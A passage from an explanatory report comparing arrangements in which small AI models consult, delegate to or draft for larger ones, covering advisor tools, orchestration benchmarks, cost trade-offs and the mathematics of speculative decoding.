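In the experiments so far, the strong model managed the whole task and delegated parts of it to weaker ones. Some developers instead have a cheap model run the task and consult an expensive one when it needs help, much as production workers in Garicano's hierarchy refer the problems they can't solve to the level above. A company that used human-level AI this way would have it advise weaker systems rather than manage them.

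### One call to Anthropic's advisor

Anthropic added an advisor tool to its developer platform in April 2026. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which Sonnet or Haiku does the whole job and can ask Opus for guidance. The company's documentation, Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, explains what happens during a call. Suppose Sonnet is writing a program that has to shut down without losing unfinished requests:

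1. Sonnet reads the existing code, finds two ways to handle the shutdown and can't tell which is safer. It calls the advisor. The call contains no question, only the signal that Sonnet wants advice.
2. Anthropic's servers send Opus the user's request, the list of tools, and every step Sonnet has taken, with the results.
3. Opus returns a plan, a correction or a recommendation to stop. It can't use tools, so it has to rely on what Sonnet has already found.
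4. The advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens, goes into Sonnet's context without Opus's reasoning. Sonnet then writes the program.

Because Sonnet doesn't have to write a brief, Opus has to read the whole context so far, which can cost far more than the advice. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, writes 15,000 tokens, and ends with 50,000 tokens in its context. It consults Opus 5.5 once when its context reaches 10,000 tokens and again at the end, and Opus produces 1,600 tokens each time, including its thinking. At current list prices, the early call costs about 7 cents and the late one about 23 cents, including 20 cents for reading. The table assumes that every model takes the same number of steps and that only the agent's own context is cached.

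| | Agent's own work | Two consultations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone | $0.75 | | $0.75 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with Opus | $0.38 | $0.30 | $0.68 |
| Sonnet 5.5 alone | $0.38 | | $0.38 |
| Haiku 5.5 with Opus | $0.02 | $0.30 | $0.33 |

Two consultations use up most of what Sonnet saves over Opus, and they make Haiku almost as expensive as Sonnet. The advice can pay for itself by preventing wasted steps, but the early consultation would have to shorten Sonnet's work by about a fifth to do so. That is plausible if Sonnet was about to choose the wrong design.

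At launch, Anthropic reported that an Opus advisor raised Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. But Sonnet could think before answering when it worked alone, while the run with the advisor had extra instructions and thinking turned off. Turning off thinking saves money by itself, so these figures don't show how much the advisor saved.

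The result for Haiku on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, is easier to interpret because thinking was off in every run. Haiku answered 19.7% of 1,266 questions correctly alone and 41.2% with Opus. The pair scored 29% below Sonnet, which must have scored about 58%, but cost 85% less. That might suit a company that can tolerate many wrong answers, although Sonnet might also have done better with thinking on.

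### Small models ask too seldom

A weak lead has to recognise when a problem is beyond its ability, which can be as hard as solving the problem. In Anthropic's guide *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, Lehrburger (2026) tested newer models on ten fictional car insurance claims. For each claim, the agent looks up the policy, the customer's history and a fraud score, then applies a long manual to approve the claim, deny it, send it to a supervisor or refer it to the fraud unit. Each arrangement handled the ten claims twice.

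| | Correct, of 20 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 11 | 1.9 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 advisor | 16 | 11.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5 alone, low effort | 17 | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 advisor | 16 | 6.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5 alone, medium effort | 20 | 5.0 cents |
| Opus 5 alone, low effort | 20 | 12.1 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 workers, Sonnet 5 decides | 18 | 1.9 cents |

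When the small models consulted Opus, they got the claim right. They made their mistakes on borderline cases that they decided without asking. Lehrburger concludes that a lead needs good judgment to recognise a hard case, which a weak lead lacks. Ten claims are too few to rank arrangements with similar scores, but the costs are clear enough. Haiku with an advisor cost more than twice as much as Sonnet alone and almost as much as Opus on low effort.

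The last row shows the more familiar arrangement, with the stronger model in charge. Five Haiku workers gathered the facts, and Sonnet decided from their reports and a short list of rules taken from the manual. Both times, Sonnet wrongly denied a claim involving an unauthorised driver. The driver was the policyholder's son, who lived at home, and the short list left out the exception that covered him. The error here came from a bad summary rather than a failure to ask. The arrangement wasn't good value either, since better caching of the manual later cut the cost of Sonnet alone to 2.3 cents, with every claim still correct.

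Anthropic has tried to make small models consult the advisor more often. When Haiku 4.5 hadn't done so in its first turn, a short reminder raised its pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly hurt Opus. Anthropic found that a stricter instruction, which makes Haiku consult the advisor before it first changes a file, raised its pass rate on programming tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4 points.

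Asking too early can also lower performance. On tasks where the lead would normally first ask at the seventh turn or later, a reminder to ask at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The advisor has little to read that early, and an early call can replace a better one later.

Larger models are not necessarily better at deciding when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, which could act on their own prediction or pass the decision to a human. Some were overconfident and acted when they should have asked, while others handed over decisions they could have made themselves. Neither size nor design explained the differences. If that also holds when the expert is another AI, improving the small model may not be enough to make it ask at the right times.

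### Letting something else decide when to ask

A separate program can decide when the lead should consult the stronger model. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with Gemini 3 Flash on low effort as the lead and Gemini 3.1 Pro on high effort as the stronger model. The program can act before each new instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the lead delivers its result.

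It looks at three things: how far the job has got (four stages), whether the latest output contains an error (yes, no, or no output yet), and whether the lead has already had advice. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations. During training, the program tries both asking and staying silent, and scores each attempt by

*Y* − *κN*,

where *Y* is 1 if the lead solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of consultations and *κ* is the price put on each one. In each situation, it then makes the choice that led to the better average score. It never asks the lead how confident it is.

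The table shows results on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs. The lead could consult up to four times per task unless the table gives another limit.

| When the lead gets advice | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| When the lead decides to ask | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| At random moments | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| By fixed rules: start, end and when stuck | 41.3% | $21.50 |
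| At every opportunity | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| When the trained program decides | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| At every opportunity, up to ten | 54.7% | $27.81 |
| Strong model does the whole job | 62.0% | $45.90 |

The lead asked for advice 2.78 times per task under the trained program but only 0.41 times on its own, mostly in the last third of the job. On its own, it still gained about 2.6 percentage points for each extra dollar spent, nearly as much as the 2.8 points under the program. Like the models in Lehrburger's test, it seems to have made good use of the advice it got, but it asked too rarely.

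A company may be able to fix that without a trained program. With a limit of four consultations, a lead that asks at every opportunity uses them up early. Raising the limit to ten let it solve more tasks than the trained program did. This cost 26% more, but still about 40% less than using the strong model throughout. If each consultation is cheap, the best fixed policy may be to ask often.

The trained program did best where tasks resembled each other. In simulated customer-service conversations, it raised the success rate from 72.5% to 93.3%, close to the strong model's 98.3%, at about a third of the strong model's cost. On the more varied command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, it solved 34.7%, no more than the fixed rules did and far below the strong model's 51.3%. It also learned to consult the strong model at different points depending on the type of work. On programming tasks, more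 than half of its consultations came just before delivery, while in customer service most came in the middle of the job.

Even with good timing, the main problem in 58% of the programming tasks that still failed under the trained program was that the lead ignored relevant advice. A lead therefore has to be good enough to act on advice as well as ask for it. Anthropic suggests instructing the lead to give the advice serious weight and not to treat a test it wrote itself as evidence that the advice is wrong.

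The stronger system may not be able to solve the problem either. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) paired a junior and a senior model on 257 short programming problems, and the senior tended to fail on the same hard problems as the junior. As in Ide and Talamàs's model, the stronger system mostly receives the harder problems.

### Small leads that give work to stronger models

In another version of the arrangement, the small lead model gives whole questions or subtasks to stronger models, which do the work and send back results rather than only giving advice. Nvidia trained a model to do this with a method called ToolOrchestra, released in 2025. Nvidia's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* describes the model, Orchestrator-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and can call search tools, specialised models and large general ones.

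Nvidia trained an existing small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem in many ways, and training makes the ways that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, what the attempt cost and how long it took. Each problem comes with a user's preferences, so the model also learns to spend more when the user cares most about accuracy and less when the user wants a cheap answer. The training used only 552 synthetic problems.

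The table compares Orchestrator-8B with frontier models of the time on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), FRAMES (questions that combine facts from several sources) and τ²-Bench (customer service). Costs are relative to Orchestrator-8B's.

| Lead | Other models available | Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 3.0 |
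| Qwen3-8B, before training | No | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 5.7 |

Orchestrator-8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5 using ordinary tools, at less than a third of the cost. Most of its ability came from the models it called. Access to them raised the untrained Qwen3-8B from 4.7 to 30.6 on the exam, and training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. The small model learned in training when expensive help was worth paying for, a skill that small models usually lack when they run the job.

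The comparison is less fair to the large leads because none of them had the same training as Orchestrator-8B. GPT-5 did much worse when it could use other models, so it was probably passing them questions it could have answered better itself. A large model with that training might have beaten Orchestrator-8B, although each of its own steps would have cost more.

Small leads do worse when the job has to be split up and the results combined. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had ten models lead the same pool of workers on 400 tasks, including finding the cause of a software failure and writing a survey of many papers. The leads had to delegate all the work. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 as lead, the large Qwen3.5-397B 40.6 and the much smaller Qwen3-30B 25.2. The best single worker averaged 24.4 without a lead, only 0.8 points below the team led by Qwen3-30B.

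The smaller Qwen model also often cost more than the larger one while doing worse, because a poor lead has workers repeat work and needs more rounds to finish. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, however, the smaller model, Qwen3-30B, scored 69 and the larger one 64. Combining the workers' results was the hardest part for most leads. The setup may understate the value of a strong lead, because leads could not do any of the work themselves.

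Some of what a good lead knows can be written down. Gao and colleagues gave four other leads notes drawn from GPT-5.4's runs, covering useful workflows, small tricks and what each worker was good at. Scores rose in 14 of 16 comparisons. The notes on the workers' strengths helped GPT-5.4 itself the most. But all the notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so they may help less with unfamiliar work.

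### Paying for the lead or for the workers

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between a strong lead with cheap workers and a weak lead with strong workers. Its system answered 165 questions from GAIA, a test that involves searching the web and reading files. The lead wrote each worker's brief and chose the worker's tools and sometimes its model, but couldn't do the work itself.

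| Lead | Workers | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.9% | $0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mixed | 72.1% | $0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, after learning about costs | Mixed | 75.2% | $0.57 |

Training Qwen3-8B on 2,000 records of Gemini leading a team raised its score by 11.5 points. The trained Qwen lead still only matched a Gemini lead with DeepSeek workers, and it cost almost five times as much. On this test, money was much better spent on the lead than on the workers. The comparison isn't quite symmetrical, though, because the cheap worker wasn't very weak. DeepSeek V3.2 alone did nearly as well as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

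In the last two rows, the lead chose a model for each worker. To teach it about prices, Ruan and colleagues ran five rounds in which another model read records of the lead's work, with the scores and costs, and rewrote the lead's instructions. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the cost fell by 18.5%, but a much simpler method would have done as well. If the company randomly sent 60% of the questions to teams with Gemini workers and the rest to teams with DeepSeek workers, it would get about 75% right for $0.53 per question. The lead had learned to avoid some bad choices, but not yet to match workers to subtasks better than chance.

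### General practitioners and specialists

A general practitioner sees patients first and refers some to specialists. This works partly because most complaints are common and the GP can treat them. Guidelines also tell GPs to refer patients with certain signs, such as a mole that has changed shape, even if the GP thinks it is harmless, so referral doesn't depend only on the GP feeling unsure. And if the treatment fails, the patient usually comes back.

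A small model running a job needs similar support. Lehrburger suggests consulting the stronger model whenever an insurance claim exceeds a set payout or its fraud score falls in a set range, because software can check both without judgment. In programming, a failed test can reveal a problem the small model missed, much as a patient's return visit can. Without such signals, the company depends on the small model to identify the cases it can't handle.

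Unlike a medical specialist, who can examine the patient again, Anthropic's advisor can't run tools. If the lead never opened the file that contains the bug, the advisor has to guess that the file matters.

The choice between the two arrangements depends on how many jobs need an expert and how many of those the small lead misses. Suppose a strong lead's share of each job costs *S*, while a consultation costs *A*. A share *q* of jobs needs the expert, and the small lead fails to ask in a share *u* of those. Each job it wrongly handles alone costs the company *E*. If everything else costs the same and the strong lead would have got these jobs right, the small lead is cheaper when

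*q*(1 − *u*)*A* + *quE* < *S*.

For example, let *S* be 10 cents and *A* 20 cents, and suppose one job in 20 needs the expert. If the small lead misses 40% of those jobs, it saves money only if a mistake costs less than $4.70. If a simple rule cuts the misses to 10%, the limit rises to about $18. Mistakes in routine customer messages may cost less than these limits, but mistakes in insurance claims and medical records usually won't.

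A weak lead is therefore most likely to be the better choice when there are many similar jobs, most don't need the stronger system, and visible signs identify the ones that do. A strong lead is better when the hard part is working out what to do or combining the results. It can then delegate the reading and searching to a small model, which can do that work without being given the reason for it.

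Anthropic notes that the advisor helps less as the lead model's ability approaches the advisor's. But if the lead is much weaker, it may fail to call the advisor or to carry out its advice. A human-level AI would give better advice than today's Opus, but a model like Haiku 4.5 would still have to call it at the right times.

The strong model can also do the whole job at low effort, so that no weaker model needs to ask it for help. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports that Opus 5 at low effort handled customer-support tickets with 98.9% accuracy for 2.6 cents each. On the hardest programming tasks, however, Claude Fable 5 solved only 11.5% at low effort, compared with 30.9% at maximum effort, which cost about three and a half times as much.

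Martin's support tickets also suggest a cheaper way to use an expert. Sonnet 5 at low effort got 88.9% of tickets right at a cost of 1 cent each. Claude read the tickets Sonnet had failed and added rules for handling them to Sonnet's instructions. Sonnet's accuracy rose to 98.9% at the same cost, and it scored 90.5% on 14 new tickets. The company pays for advice like this once, and Sonnet can benefit from it without having to recognise which tickets are hard.

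## Small draft models inside a large model's text generation

Checking the result of a delegated subtask costs money and still misses some errors. *Speculative decoding* avoids both problems, but only for generating text token by token. A small *draft model* guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks the guesses all at once, keeps those that pass and replaces the first one that fails. This produces text faster without changing its quality.

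Groups at Google and DeepMind developed the method independently. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) published first, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) tested it on a much larger model in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

### Why checking takes so little time

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The software that runs the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For each run, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias explain in their retrospective *Looking back at speculative decoding* (2024) that modern AI chips can usually do hundreds of operations for every byte they fetch, while generating text takes only a few. Most of the chip's arithmetic capacity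 therefore sits idle.

The model can't normally use that capacity to write several tokens at once, because each token depends on the one before. A draft removes this obstacle. Given the draft "the cat sat down", the large model can work out in a single run what it would have written after "the", "the cat" and "the cat sat", so it fetches its parameters once instead of once per word. Chen and colleagues point out that the other main delays, from reading the stored context and passing results between chips, also hardly grow when the draft is short.

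Small models can often guess correctly because a lot of text is easy to predict. In the retrospective's example, "The square root of 7 is 2.646", the 7 only repeats the question, but 2.646 has to come from calculation or memory.

Checking several drafted tokens at once can take longer in large models that use only part of their parameters for each token. Different tokens use different parts, so the model may have to fetch more parameters to check them all. Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* warns that, for this reason, drafting may not speed up one Gemma 4 model on some hardware when the model handles one request at a time.

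### The rule for accepting a drafted token

Let *q* be the probability the small model gave to the token it drafted, and *p* the probability the large model gives to the same token. The software accepts the token with probability

min(1, *p*/*q*).

Speculative decoding always keeps a drafted token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model does, and sometimes rejects it if the large model gives it a lower one. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft, which followed from the rejected token, and draws a replacement from a new distribution. To calculate this distribution, it subtracts the small model's probability from the large model's for every token in the vocabulary, sets negative results to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. If the whole draft is accepted, the large model's run also supplies one extra token.

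Suppose the text so far is "The most well known movie director is" and there are only two possible next words. The large model gives "Steven" a probability of 70% and "Quentin" 30%, while the small model gives them 40% and 60%.

| | Steven | Quentin |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability, *p* | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Small model's probability, *q* | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of accepting the word if drafted | 1 | 0.5 |
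| Drafted and accepted | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Chosen after a rejection | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The small model drafts "Quentin" 60% of the time, and the software rejects half of those drafts. The replacement is always "Steven", because it is the only word with a higher probability under the large model than under the small one. The final word probabilities match the large model's exactly.

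The same holds for any vocabulary. A token is drafted and accepted with probability *q* × min(1, *p*/*q*), which equals min(*p*, *q*). The total chance of a rejection is the sum of max(0, *p* − *q*) over all tokens, so the scaling cancels out and rejections add max(0, *p* − *q*) to each token's probability. Adding this to min(*p*, *q*) gives *p*.

A simpler rule would have the large model make its own random choice and accept the draft only if the two matched. This would be just as exact but would reject many good guesses. If both models chose evenly among the same 100 numbers, their choices would match only once in 100 times on average, whereas the rule above would accept every draft because the models' probabilities are identical.

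A poor draft model can therefore slow the large model down but can't make its text worse. When Chen and colleagues tested this on programming problems, the large model solved 45.1% without drafting and 47.0% with it, a difference they attributed to chance. The guarantee is possible because the right answer is defined as whatever the large model would have written, including any mistakes.

### The time saved after paying for the draft

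Suppose the small model drafts *k* tokens and each passes with probability *a*, independently of the others. One check then yields an average of

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*<sup>*k*</sup> = (1 − *a*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (1 − *a*)

tokens. The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies itself, *a* is the chance that the first drafted token passes, *a*² the chance that the first two do, and so on. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, the average is about 3.4 tokens. Independence is a simplification, since some passages are easy throughout and others are hard throughout.

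Drafting also takes time. If a run of the small model takes *c* times as long as a run of the large one, the speed-up is

(1 − *a*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / ((1 − *a*)(1 + *kc*)).

With *c* = 0.05, the 3.4 tokens take 1.2 times as long as one token normally would, so the large model writes 2.8 times as fast. With *c* = 0.2, it writes only 1.9 times as fast.

Leviathan and colleagues tried three draft models of different sizes with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on English-to-German translation. In the runs below, T5-XXL always chose the most likely token, and the draft model drafted seven tokens at a time.

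| Draft model's parameters | Acceptance rate, *a* | Relative time, *c* | Predicted speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 0.75 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 250 million | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 800 million | 0.82 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The weakest assistant gave the largest speed-up, because the larger ones guessed better but not by enough to make up for the extra time they took. When T5-XXL chose words at random according to their probabilities, the speed-ups were smaller (2.6, 2.4 and 1.4), but the assistants ranked in the same order.

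Chen and colleagues trained a draft model with 4 billion parameters for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and took 14.1 milliseconds per token. The draft model had few layers, so it took only 1.8 milliseconds per token. With the draft model, Chinchilla generated summaries about twice as fast and code 2.46 times as fast, probably because code contains many standard phrases.

Beyond a certain length, longer drafts slow generation down, because a single wrong guess makes everything after it useless. *A Sparse Glimpse of the Whole* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a drafting method called MagicDec made a model 1.74 times as fast with two-token drafts. With 16-token drafts, the acceptance rate fell to 6.3% and the model ran at about a third of its normal speed.

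### Busy servers

Speculative decoding saves time but requires more arithmetic. In the example with *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, the large model evaluates five positions to get 3.4 tokens, so it does about 50% more arithmetic than it would without a draft. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time when the chip would otherwise be idle, waiting for memory. But providers usually process many customers' requests together, which uses that idle capacity, so every rejected token takes up capacity that another customer's request could have used.

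*SpecPilot* (2026) measured the effect of drafting on Qwen3.8-27B, the model used for the routine work in Gu and Lin's tests. The model ran 3.40 times as fast when it served one request and 1.89 times as fast when it served 24 at once. Meta reports similar speed-ups for large groups of requests in *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), where its Llama models ran 1.4 to 2.0 times as fast.

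The Chinese company DeepSeek long limited its drafts to a single token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the large model accepted that token 85% to 90% of the time and generated text 1.8 times as fast. Always drafting more tokens would have reduced the total output of busy servers.

*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced it for DeepSeek-V4. The new system drafts up to five tokens and estimates how likely the large model is to accept each one. When the servers have spare capacity, the large model evaluates four to six tokens per request instead of two. As the servers fill up, the system first drops the tokens least likely to be accepted. On real customer traffic, text reached each user of the smaller V4-Flash 60% to 85% faster than under the old system, at the same total output.

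The company can also use the gain to save money. At a guaranteed speed of 80 tokens per second for each user, the servers produced 51% more text in total. If the servers cost the same to run, each token costs about a third less, on top of whatever the one-token drafts were already saving.

### From separate draft models to built-in ones

Chen and colleagues considered building the drafting into the large model, or giving the draft model access to the large model's internal calculations. They thought both options would probably produce good drafts but were less practical than using a separate small model. Developers have since adopted both approaches.

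EAGLE drafters start from what the large model has already computed, whereas a separate draft model has to process the whole context itself. The core of the drafter in *EAGLE-3* (2025) is a single layer of the kind that large models stack by the dozen. According to *ConFu* (2026), it receives results from an early, a middle and the final layer of the large model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the drafter's size at 1% to 2% of the large model's, and Google Cloud's *From research to production* puts it at 2% to 5%. Developers can add an EAGLE drafter to a finished model. *Attention Drift* (2026) describes EAGLE-3 as the dominant design among drafters that guess one token at a time in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models.

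**Multi-token prediction.** DeepSeek-V3 learned to draft during its original training. Its drafting module has one layer of its own and shares the parts of the main model that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into probabilities. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that learning to predict further ahead also improved the main model, which a separate draft model couldn't have done. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that use the design. Google also uses the name "multi-token prediction" for the drafters it released for its Gemma 4 models in May 2026. *Accelerating Gemma 4* (Lacombe and Grootendorst, 2026) says these drafters make the models up to three times as fast.

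*Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) compares separate and built-in drafters on the same large model, Llama-3.1-70B, serving one request at a time.

| Drafter | Average accepted length, in tokens | Tokens per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, 8 billion parameters | 7.18 | 20.3 | 1.63 |
| Separate model, 1 billion parameters | 5.41 | 26.9 | 2.08 |
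| EAGLE-3 | 4.07 | 35.4 | 3.28 |

As with T5-XXL, the drafter with the most accurate guesses was the slowest overall. The last column makes EAGLE-3's lead look too large, because Llama without a drafter ran more slowly in EAGLE-3's test than in the other two. In tokens per second, EAGLE-3 was 32% faster than the separate 1-billion-parameter model, but only 7% faster on a second set of tasks.

One possible advantage of a separate draft model is that it can run on other hardware and prepare the next draft while the large model is still checking the last one. To do this, the draft model has to predict how the check will turn out. Zeng and Zanette improve the prediction by fixing the random numbers for the check in advance. With this change, a separate 1-billion-parameter model made Llama-3.1-70B 2.72 times as fast, compared with 2.40 times without it.

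In Apple's *Mirror Speculative Decoding*, the two models also run at the same time on different hardware, and the result was 30% better than EAGLE-3 on average. The start-up Exstill wants to give the draft model its own chip. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) predict speed-ups of up to 6.6 times, based on a simulation because nobody has made the chip yet. If such hardware becomes common, the move towards built-in drafters could reverse.

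### Has the assistant disappeared?

The separate draft model in Zeng and Zanette's test is a complete system that could hold a simple conversation without Llama-3.1-70B, so it counts as assistant-level AI. An EAGLE-3 drafter can't write anything without the large model's internal results, and according to Google's documentation, the Gemma 4 drafter "is not independent". Neither drafter is a separate system, so in that sense these setups no longer include an assistant.

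The division of labour is still there, though. A small calculation guesses the predictable tokens, and a larger one checks them. The assistant seems to have become part of the expert. Something similar happened when professionals began typing their own letters, but typing takes up a professional's expensive time, while in the large model a part that uses less computation still does the guessing.

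The two arrangements can overlap, as they do in DeepSeek's newest drafter. DeepSeek trains it only after the large model is finished, and it has three layers of its own, but it still depends on the large model's internal results. Researchers don't usually count such a drafter as a helper. DeepSeek V4 Flash may well have been using one when Ding and colleagues tested it as a single agent on office tasks.

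Larger assistants are less likely to be built into the large model. Building in the drafter makes sense because it needs the same context as the large model and exchanges a few tokens with it hundreds of times in a long answer. But a worker that reads forty web pages is useful because it keeps those pages out of the lead model's context.

The large model has to process every token it accepts, so even an instant drafter can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*), which is five when *a* = 0.8. Drafting also doesn't reduce the amount of text the large model has to read, whereas a small worker can take over much of that reading.
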